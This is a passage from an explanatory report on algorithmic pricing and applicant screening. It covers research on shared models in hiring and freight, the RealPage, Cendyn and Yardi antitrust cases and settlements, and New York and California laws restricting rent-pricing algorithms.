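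Results can also depend as much on the design of a test as on the applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a reliable demographic effect. The models nearly always recognised an obvious test as a test, and favoured whichever candidate came first in a list. The mortgage results came from changing neighbourhood figures, not names, so these findings don't contradict them. If two models both favour the first candidate in a list, their choices will look alike because of the list's order, whoever the candidates are.

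### A freight market that broke up the consensus

Agreement between models may not last once a market responds to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 firms that used language models to choose among 20 hauliers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 firms chose the same haulier. For a given set of hauliers, the most common choice was the same for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

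The favourite haulier could not carry everyone's goods, so many firms had to use their second or third choice. It also raised its price. On the first day, the three most popular hauliers received 79% of first choices, but by the end of the month their share of recent first choices had fallen to about 42%, compared with the 18% they would have received if firms had chosen at random. Hauliers with no customer ratings got work and built up a record. In a version where prices adjusted more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose its lead but ended up in much the same position, so the capacity limits seem to have caused most of its decline.

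The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the benefit to the firms buying haulage. Dividing these firms among three companies' models reduced the final concentration by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. Showing how much capacity each haulier had left worked much better, reducing the top three hauliers' share to 29%.

Rental housing has a similar capacity limit, because a tenant every landlord wants can rent only one flat. Lenders with a fixed cut-off have no such limit, so agreement between models could last much longer in lending.

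### A measurement from a deployed hiring system

Evidence from systems in use is rare. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. It found that every available system misclassified some of the same inputs, and that improvements to individual systems rarely helped with those inputs. These findings don't show whether systems that screen applicants refuse the same people.

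*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Four of its five authors also wrote the 2022 paper. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics' database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants seldom look at those the software has not recommended.

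Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, about 3% would have received none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% under the same rough assumption. The study uses a better baseline, which takes into account the rejection rate of each position a person applied to, and the observed rate was significantly above it for every number of applications. The result for four applications is much more reliable than the result for ten, which is based on only 522 people, about 20 of whom received no recommendation.

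Employers using the same model had little effect on the excess. Employers shared 42 models, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. Bommasani and colleagues point instead to the data. An applicant played the games once, and pymetrics reused the results for 330 days, so different models that gave similar weight to those results would tend to reject the same person. Reuse of models within a single employer may also have contributed. Pymetrics used about 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so some people who applied twice to one employer were presumably assessed by the same model both times.

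The researchers also checked whether any applicant was rejected by every model. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. However, people do not apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to models that had screened applicants with overlapping job searches, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

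For comparison, the researchers analysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The observed rate of total rejection was close to the baseline. For four applications, it was 28.9% against an expected 33.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from centralised screening by one vendor.

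This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants differ in quality. Such differences push total rejection above the baseline even if firms share no software, as with the strong and weak borrowers in the earlier example. The study clearly shows that rejections fell on the same people more often than chance would predict. But the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of applicant quality, so the study does not show how much of this came from the shared vendor.

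Its finding on race does not depend on that question. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This passes the US rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. An audit of a vendor's combined results can therefore miss problems at individual firms, just as an audit of one firm can miss problems in the wider market.

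### From jobs to loans and flats

The role of shared data is the part of the hiring study most likely to apply to credit. Two lenders with different models often use the same credit file, much as two employers' models used the same game results. Both lenders could refuse someone whose file contains an error or little information. The same could happen to tenants when screening companies use the same eviction records.

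Full sharing of one model probably matters more in US mortgages than it did at pymetrics. Most lenders use the systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so a borrower who tries a second lender may well be assessed by the same system again.

The rates of exclusion found in hiring do not carry over to lending. Credit records describe whether people repaid past debts, and real differences in risk should make lenders agree even if each builds its own model. A high rate of people refused by every lender is therefore less surprising than a high rate refused by every employer. Lenders have an advantage over the hiring researchers because they eventually learn whether the people they accepted repaid.

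The tests on language models also apply better to the software that lenders and landlords are beginning to buy than to most of what they use now. An older credit model uses a fixed list of numbers, and its builders choose what it predicts and which borrowers it learns from. When two lenders buy general-purpose language models, those models share much of their training text and have had similar post-training, even if the lenders share no customer records.

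## The RealPage case: what the court record shows

Renters, the federal government and several states accuse the Texas company RealPage of using landlords' private records to recommend rents to competing landlords. None of the pricing experiments tested this arrangement. RealPage has settled with the federal government without admitting wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether it broke the law. Most of what the public knows about how its software works therefore comes from the government's allegations, which have not been tested at trial.

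### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage sells three pricing programs: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the federal settlement, AIRM and YieldStar relied on confidential data from competing landlords. The programs collected this data from the software landlords use to manage leases and rent payments. It included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. LRO used data that landlords typed in themselves, which sometimes included competitors' private figures.

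Signed leases contain information that advertisements lack. If a flat is advertised at $2,000 a month but the one-year lease includes a free month, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. A competitor who sees only the advertisement may not know how much the landlord discounted the rent to find a tenant.

The government alleges that RealPage used the pooled data both to train its models and to calculate each day's recommendations. AIRM has three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal rent and one after. The program combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand for each floor plan, a group of flats with the same layout.

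Suppose ten leases on two-bedroom flats end in June, and the model estimates that each tenant has a 60% chance of renewing. The program would forecast four vacancies. It compares expected demand with a target number of new leases, and recommends a higher rent if that demand is strong enough. Cutting the target from four leases to three also raises the recommended rent, because the building needs fewer new tenants. The settlement bars RealPage from artificially reducing this target.

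Competitors' data also entered the daily calculation directly. The software compared a building's rents with those in the local market, partly using surveys in which RealPage and landlords phoned or emailed competing buildings. If a building had too few records of its own, the software could use another building's. Two competing landlords whose software used the same records would tend to react to demand in the same way.

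The limits on recommended rents are the government's clearest example of a design that favoured increases. The program used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling. It allegedly never recommended a rent below the floor, but it could go above the ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200, and that without limits the program would recommend $1,700, $2,000 and $2,300 equally often. If it raises the $1,700 recommendation to the floor but leaves the $2,300 one above the ceiling, the average rises from $2,000 to about $2,033.

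A landlord acting alone might choose a rule that limits rent cuts, to avoid hasty discounts, but would risk losing tenants to buildings that cut their rents further. The risk is smaller if the neighbours' software follows the same rule. The government therefore argues that the rule aligns competitors as well as raising one landlord's rents. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

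### Rejecting a recommendation

The dispute is over how freely landlords could ignore the software's recommendations. The government does not allege that they had to follow them. According to the complaint, a manager who wants to override a recommendation must give a business reason. A RealPage pricing advisor, who helps landlords use the software, reviews the reason and can take a disagreement to the manager's superior. Managers can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, and the auto-accept setting accepts it without any action from them.

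The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), a formal comment on the settlement, describes rejecting a recommended rent as difficult and time-consuming and adds that RealPage encourages landlords to use auto-accept. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, prices ended lower partly because participants overrode the pricing program. A landlord's staff are less likely to override a program if they have to justify every lower rent.

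RealPage also hosted meetings where, according to the government, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends based on private data. If so, landlords shared information directly as well as through the software. A landlord who heard a rival explain its plans would have had less reason to fear that the rival would undercut it.

The government quotes internal remarks as evidence of intent. RealPage and landlords used the phrase "a rising tide raises all ships" to describe how the software moved prices. In its August 2024 announcement of the case, the Justice Department quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data could help the landlord find a $50 increase instead of a $10 one. A landlord said the algorithm used other subscribers' data to suggest rents and called this "classic price fixing".

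RealPage disputes the harm, and its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company believes its handling of data has reduced both rents and vacancies and helped competition. Lower rents are possible in theory, at least in months when demand is weak, as in Harrington's model of a vendor that tracks demand well. But a hard floor would stop the software from recommending the deepest cuts in those months, which is difficult to reconcile with the company's argument. RealPage denies wrongdoing, but its denial does not settle whether the floor worked as the government describes.

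### From the first lawsuits to a final judgment

The case followed a 2022 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, in which legal experts warned that RealPage's help with setting rents could produce cartel-like behaviour. Renters then filed class actions (suits on behalf of large groups) against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, the courts combined these suits into one proceeding in April 2023. A federal court in Tennessee has handled it.

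The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage separately in North Carolina on 23 August 2024. They accused it of making agreements with landlords to share sensitive information and align prices. They also accused it of monopolising the market for rent-pricing software, arguing that its store of private data kept out competitors that did not collect such data. In January 2025 they added six large landlords to the suit. The Trump administration continued the case after taking office that month.

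Five of the six landlords have since agreed to settle with the federal government, as has RealPage:

| Company | Date of proposed federal settlement |
|---|---|
| Cortland | 7 January 2025 |
| Greystar | 8 August 2025 |
| RealPage | 24 November 2025 |
| LivCor | 23 December 2025 |
| Willow Bridge | 6 July 2026 |
| Pinnacle | 4 September 2026 |
| Camden | None by September 2026 |

Cortland settled on the day the government added it to the case, according to the Justice Department's list of filings in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. The court approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026. Greystar is the country's largest landlord. Pinnacle's settlement still needed the court's approval when Multifamily Dive reported it in September.

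RealPage's own settlement is now a final judgment. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May, although the summary under that headline called it preliminary. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the next day that the judge had approved the deal. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages and confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that it did not end the state's own claims.

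The court approved the settlement without finding that the government's allegations were true. A US judge reviewing an antitrust settlement asks whether it falls within a broad range of outcomes that serve the public interest. The government settled to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

### What RealPage may still do

The settlement restricts RealPage's data and redesigns some features, but lets the company keep selling all three programs. These are its main terms:

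| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Daily recommendations | No private data from competing landlords, with two exceptions |
| Training data | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease |
| Geography | Current models may use no variable narrower than a state; new models may use none narrower than the whole country |
| Floor and ceiling | Rents may fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, and the landlord chooses the percentage |
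| Auto-accept | Each landlord sets its own conditions |
| Rejections | RealPage may not obstruct them, or require or reward acceptance |
| Surveys and meetings | No new surveys of competitors' private data, and no meetings about pricing strategies or private market data |
| Monitor | A monitor checks compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months |
| Duration | Seven years, or as few as four if the government decides the judgment is no longer needed |

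RealPage pays no fine. The government may inspect its code, and the monitor, whom RealPage pays, must report to the government every year.

The exceptions for daily recommendations are narrow. If a building has less than two years of records and its landlord has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing landlords in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024.

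The settlement sets a minimum age for training data. It treats lease data at least 16 months old as coming from a lease that has ended, because most US leases last 12 months and only about 7% run longer. RealPage is also barred from training its models on private rents, except for the model that predicts how tenants respond to a renewal offer, which requires the offered rent.

The government reasoned that models with state-level variables were unlikely to harm competition in local markets, since states tend to be larger than the metropolitan areas in its complaint. That reasoning is weaker for a small state where one city has most of the flats, because a statewide estimate there could be close to a local one.

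These rules mainly curb the pooling of private data. The software should no longer react to a burst pipe in a neighbouring building before that building advertises its flats. But it may still follow public rents, and Brown and MacKay's work shows that fast reactions to public prices can raise them even without private data. The terms remove features the government regarded as suspicious, but they leave RealPage free to choose the software's goal and don't require it to maximise each building's profit separately.

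Opinions differ on whether the settlement is enough. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court in May 2026 that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft dismissed the federal case as "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual. RealPage told ProPublica that the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned". That would explain why it expected no disruption for its clients, but the changes were not necessarily minor.

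Some landlords accepted stricter limits than RealPage. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats, may not use outside pricing software trained on other companies' data, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). RealPage's settlement allows it to train its software on competing landlords' old leases. Taken literally, the two settlements would bar Willow Bridge from using the standard product that RealPage may sell.

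The settlement also bars Willow Bridge from using its own pricing software to combine private data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. Without this rule, a management company could become the hub of a conspiracy even if it stopped using RealPage. Willow Bridge also may not agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product, or attend RealPage's meetings.

### Money for renters and claims still open

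The renters' class actions have produced far more money than the federal case. The Tennessee court gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court found the terms fair and adequate in a filing of 15 October 2026. She quotes a legal expert who said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

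Nine states have made their own deals with landlords in the North Carolina case. Greystar agreed to pay them $7 million, as Courthouse News reported, and LivCor agreed to pay the same amount. The judge entered LivCor's agreement as a final judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves nothing for the states to pursue against it. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject this argument. If the court agrees with the states, they could still take RealPage to trial over the practices it has promised the federal government to stop.

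The District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State have sued separately. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that these governments may seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but that the renters' settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents. The ruling limits how much more money renters can get, but the governments can still seek further changes in conduct.

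The District of Columbia has settled with some of the landlords it sued. Two agreed to pay $1.4 million and change their practices (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Two others settled for a total of $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). Kentucky has settled with Greystar.

### Evidence of design, intent and effect

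The court record is most useful for understanding how the software was designed. Government filings name the models, list the data and describe individual features in detail, and RealPage agreed to equally detailed rules about them. Agreeing to change a feature is not an admission that it worked as alleged. But the parties negotiated over how far rents may fall below a floor, so the program probably had one at some point.

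The evidence suggests intent but is one-sided. The remark about a $50 increase supports the claim that RealPage promoted competitors' data as a way to charge more. The landlord's remark about price fixing was an opinion and does not make the practice illegal. Government lawyers selected both remarks, and at a trial RealPage could have put them in context or called witnesses to dispute their meaning.

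The record contains much less about effects on rents. Prosecutors cited one landlord that began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without a comparison with similar buildings that did not use the software, this example does not show how much rents would have risen anyway.

The size of the renters' settlements does not establish how much they lost. In US antitrust law, plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so defendants may pay a large sum to avoid even a small risk of defeat. Suppose renters lost $1 billion and had a 12% chance of winning $3 billion. Ignoring legal costs, their expected award would be $360 million. It would be the same if they had lost $200 million and had a 60% chance of winning $600 million. A $360 million settlement could therefore reflect either loss.

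Renters also cannot use the federal judgment as automatic proof in another case. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that RealPage consented without a trial or a decision on any issue of fact or law.

The settlement may nevertheless help researchers measure what the software did. If private data kept rents high, rents in buildings that used the software should fall relative to rents in similar buildings that didn't, once the software stops using that data. Researchers would need to know when each building's software changed, and 24 November 2025 could be too late, because RealPage had already made some of the changes by then.

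## Where courts and legislatures draw the line

Whether landlords broke antitrust law by using RealPage's software depends mainly on whether they entered into an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and every violation requires an agreement between separate firms. A landlord who decides alone to charge a high rent does not violate Section 1, even if every other landlord in town does the same.

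### Why firms may copy each other's prices

If a petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, drivers pay more, but neither owner has broken Section 1 if each decided alone. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. A rule against it would be hard to write because competing firms have to react to each other. In the example of the two landlords, each one's best rent rises by a quarter of any increase next door, even without cooperation. A judge who bans deals between landlords can hardly also order them to ignore each other's rents.

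An agreement does not have to be written or spoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes it as, among other things, a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Direct proof is rare, so customers may rely on circumstantial evidence. Customers who show parallel prices also need "plus factors", meaning further facts that point to an agreement. The court lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances.

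In a town with three landlords, one might raise the rent while a fifth of its flats are empty, even without a conspiracy. If it expects the other two to match any rent cut, it has its own reason not to make one. The Third Circuit accepts that a motive to conspire and conduct that appears to be against a firm's own interest may prove little when a few firms dominate a market.

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, lawyers call the agreement among the competitors the rim. Ten landlords who each sign a contract with the same vendor have not, by doing so, agreed with one another, and without a rim they have not fixed prices together.

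The subject of the agreement determines what else customers must prove. Agreements among competitors to fix prices are illegal per se, so the firms lose once customers prove the agreement, whatever its effect on prices. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a particular market against any benefits. Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, although they can serve as evidence of a price-fixing agreement.

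Antitrust law's requirement of an agreement also limits what it can do about the access effect. Competitors who agree to refuse to deal with someone may commit a per se violation, but landlords who separately buy the same screening score and turn away the same family have made no such agreement.

### One vendor's software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two federal appeals courts have applied these rules to hotel-pricing software from Cendyn and reached opposite results. In both cases, hotel guests appealed after a trial judge dismissed their suit before they could demand internal documents. At that stage, a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation, so neither court decided what the software actually did.

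In the Ninth Circuit case *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests on the Las Vegas Strip originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices. They also claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room rates. The guests dropped the first claim on appeal, so the court had to assume that each hotel had bought the software independently.

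The court ruled on 15 August 2025 that the licences did not restrain competition. They did not oblige a hotel to charge a particular rate or stop it from using other software, and in the court's view they did not weaken its incentive to undercut rivals. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then sell a later check-out, but they would still compete for the same guests.

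The guests also asked the court to judge the licences as a group. The court replied that antitrust law offers no way to add up independent agreements when none harms competition by itself. In the economic models, however, a licence may have little effect when one hotel holds it and a much larger effect when every hotel on the Strip does. The judges also would not infer harm from higher prices alone, because a hotel can lawfully decide to charge more.

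The Atlantic City guests kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived their suit. These are the main differences and similarities between the two cases:

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed with each other through Cendyn |
| Private data | Each hotel supplied its own; guests did not allege pooling | Software combined data from competing hotels |
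| Recommendations accepted | About 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | About 90% |
| Overriding a price | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, for use only in extreme circumstances, and Cendyn scored hotels on overrides |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The pooled data was the strongest support for the Atlantic City claim. According to the guests, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, knew its rivals did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. The court inferred that the hotels could keep rates high because each was confident that the others would not undercut it. It added that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from such data.

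The hotels could answer, as Harrington does, that a vendor's forecasts are worth having even if no rival signs up. That explanation is weaker if a hotel knew its rivals would receive prices based on its current records. Later in the case, the hotels can try to show what they knew and why they joined.

The 90% acceptance rate mattered to the Third Circuit because the hotels argued that they could reject any recommendation. The judges answered that an agreement on prices is still price fixing if firms sometimes depart from it. The Las Vegas complaint cited the same rate, though, so it cannot explain why the rulings differed. The Ninth Circuit noted that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient.

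An acceptance rate can also exaggerate how closely a firm follows the software. Yardi says 72% of its rent recommendations are for no change. A landlord who accepted all of those would reach 90% overall by accepting only about 64% of the recommended increases and decreases. Cendyn's figure may have the same weakness, depending on how many of its recommendations left prices unchanged.

The Atlantic City guests had further evidence of a common plan. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The guests also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019, at 25% higher prices. Casinos have an extra reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble. The Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices.

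That goes too far, because overall US prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for roughly half of the increase in room rates. Brown and MacKay's models, which the court cites elsewhere, also show how fast reactions to public prices can discourage undercutting without an agreement. But the guests needed only a plausible claim for the case to continue, and the pooled data and the executive's remarks gave the court stronger grounds for that than the prices did.

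The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, which suggests they did not decide jointly. The Third Circuit gave more weight to what they did with it after 2018, when all of them were using it. Hotels that bought a program separately could later start using it together, and updates could give the program new abilities.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

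Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far apart the courts are. Before the Atlantic City ruling, Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) noted that the Ninth Circuit's view differed from the Justice Department's and predicted that appeals courts might split. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the decisions largely reconcilable, although its headline says the Third Circuit "breaks from" the Ninth. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) likewise attributes the different outcomes to what the guests alleged.

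The opinions support this reading. The Ninth Circuit wrote that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among its clients. It also said that an agreement by hotels to follow Cendyn's recommendations would be illegal, even if the recommendations were not binding. The plaintiffs in the Third Circuit case alleged both information sharing and such an agreement.

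The courts differ in how they interpret similar behaviour. The Las Vegas guests argued that Cendyn had led hotels to charge more for fewer rooms instead of trying to fill them. The Ninth Circuit saw this as ordinary profit-seeking, while the Third Circuit treated a similar change in Atlantic City as evidence of collusion. The courts may also differ in how generously they read a complaint. The trial judge in New Jersey found that the Atlantic City complaint, much like the Las Vegas one, did not clearly allege pooling, but the Third Circuit found that allegation in several of the complaint's paragraphs.

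Critics have argued that the Ninth Circuit asked for too much. In October 2025 the American Antitrust Institute urged a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*. On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. That refusal set no precedent and came three months before the Third Circuit ruled.

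### Two courts and one Yardi program

Lawsuits over Yardi's rent-pricing program, Revenue IQ, show what happens when a court can examine how the software works. Renters sued Yardi and its clients in federal court in Seattle and, separately, in California state court, claiming in both cases that landlords gave Yardi confidential records so it could calculate rents for everyone.

The Seattle judge, Robert Lasnik, allowed the federal case, *Duffy v. Yardi*, to proceed in December 2024. He treated the claims as per se price-fixing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) described this as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. The Tennessee court handling the renters' cases against RealPage, for example, had chosen the rule of reason. Lasnik wrote that landlords who used Yardi as an intermediary could have an agreement even if they never met as a group, according to MLex's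 *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024).

In *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025), Yardi gave the renters suing it the source code for its rent-recommendation program. The judge, in California's Alameda County Superior Court, found that the program could not use one client's confidential records to recommend rents to another. Instead, Yardi's staff phoned buildings, posing as prospective renters, and asked about prices. A landlord typically chose three to five comparable buildings for each type of flat, and the program could take their rents into account. It could also apply nationwide trends to a landlord's own records to predict how many flats would be available in 30 days.

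The telephone calls helped Yardi defend itself against the renters' claim of a "give to get" deal, in which landlords handed over private data in return for better prices. Yardi would not have had to trick landlords into revealing their rents if they were already sharing them under such a deal. The renters then argued that the data did not matter, because landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common program and beat the market. The judge found no evidence that landlords had agreed with each other to do this, and ruled for Yardi in October 2025 without a trial.

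Yardi (2025) called the decision "a complete victory on the merits". The decision is strong evidence about the data Revenue IQ uses but weaker evidence about what landlords said to each other, because the parties had agreed to begin by investigating only how the software handled clients' data. The judge also did not need to decide whether the program had raised rents.

Yardi then asked the Seattle court to reach the same conclusion. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reported that Lasnik largely refused in October 2026 and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords. The landlords' records might show whether they had an agreement, which the source code could not. Lasnik has not found that Revenue IQ pools private data or that landlords conspired.

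The case has since narrowed. One property manager, FPI, agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle, according to Law360's timeline of the proceedings, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. In March 2026 the judge dismissed ten out-of-state companies because the court lacked jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026).

### Four hard cases

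Suppose that in each of the following four markets, software raises the rent to 50, when landlords setting rents independently would charge 33.3. Tenants are equally badly off in each, but the landlords' liability under Section 1 depends on how they arrived at that rent.

When every landlord sends private data on current leases to one vendor, which uses all of it to recommend rents, the legality depends on what the landlords agreed to. If they agreed to follow the recommendations, they have fixed prices, which is illegal per se. If they agreed only to exchange data, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the rent of 50 would be important evidence of harm. If each landlord signed up without any understanding with the others, they have not conspired with each other. After *Cornish-Adebiyi*, renters who can show that landlords knew about the pooling and nearly always followed the recommendations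 have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, but they would still have to prove the agreement later.

**A shared vendor with public data only.** The vendor's program uses advertised rents to recommend a rent to each landlord. This is lawful under *Gibson* if the landlords bought the program independently, even if each knew the others were using it. It becomes illegal if the landlords agree to follow the recommendations. In a 1960 case that the Ninth Circuit discusses, car dealers broke the law by agreeing on a common price list as a starting point for sales, although no dealer had to charge the listed price.

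The Ninth Circuit left open how it would treat landlords that handed their pricing over to a vendor completely and could not change the result. Those landlords would give up their independence without necessarily agreeing with each other. A setting that accepts recommendations automatically is not quite the same, because a landlord can switch it off.

Landlords may buy pricing programs from separate vendors, and each program may learn to keep rents high because undercutting the others leads to a price war. This is almost certainly lawful under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the landlords have made no agreement with each other, even if the programs punish every price cut just as a cartel would. Reacting to rivals' prices is conscious parallelism, and a court has no obvious reason to treat it differently because a program does it faster or more reliably than a manager.

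The Third Circuit's remark that software can let firms collude "without ever communicating with each other" does not appear to cover this market, because the court was describing rivals who coordinate through shared software, and it still required an agreement. Landlords would be in legal trouble if they had agreed to install programs that punish price cuts. But evidence that one landlord knew its program would punish them shows only what that landlord intended, not that a rival agreed to the plan.

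**Separate language-model agents built on one base model.** Each landlord sets up its own pricing agent, but all the agents run on the same company's language model. Each agent uses only its own landlord's records and public rents, but their reasoning is similar and they settle on the same high rent. This is probably lawful too. In the closest comparison, the International Center for Law & Economics described to the Third Circuit petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet with the same formulas. The court answered that the hotels' alleged conduct went well beyond that, because Cendyn combined private data and acted as a single decision-maker for most of the market.

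A base model is more like a single decision-maker than a spreadsheet is. If one model effectively chooses every rent in a town, the landlords have lost some of the independence that antitrust law is meant to protect. Still, buying the model is an ordinary purchase, and its maker has no contract with landlords about rents. The answer would change if the AI company used one landlord's confidential records to advise another, because the case would then resemble the shared vendor with pooled data. It could also change if the agents exchanged messages promising not to cut rents. A court would probably treat such a promise as the landlords' own, although neither appeals court had to consider this.

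Most of the laboratory markets described earlier are cases of separate programs or separate agents, so their high prices are mostly of a kind that Section 1 does not reach. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested a test that the Third Circuit quotes: if "a guy named Bob" could not lawfully collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably cannot either. The test works well for pooled data, but it does not help when each landlord uses a different algorithm and the algorithms merely price in similar ways.

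### State and city bans

Legislatures can ban a type of software without requiring renters to prove a conspiracy. New York's governor signed such a ban on 16 October 2025, and it took effect in December. Multifamily Dive described it as the first statewide ban on setting residential rents with pricing algorithms. The law applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025), the software must collect data on rents, supply or leases from at least two unrelated owners or managers, process the data by computer, and recommend rents or other terms to a landlord.

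None of the three parts requires an agreement among landlords or excludes public data, so the law could cover some software that *Gibson* would allow. It applies to vendors as well as landlords, and exempts only tools for government-regulated or affordable housing programmes. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* explains that an agreement between landlords not to compete could already violate the state's older antitrust law, so the main change is the specific ban on the software.

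California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits firms in every industry from using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law defines such an algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. It also makes an agreement easier to allege by letting a plaintiff begin a case without stating facts that tend to rule out independent action. A landlord who freely follows a vendor's recommendation, with no agreement or coercion, does not violate this law.

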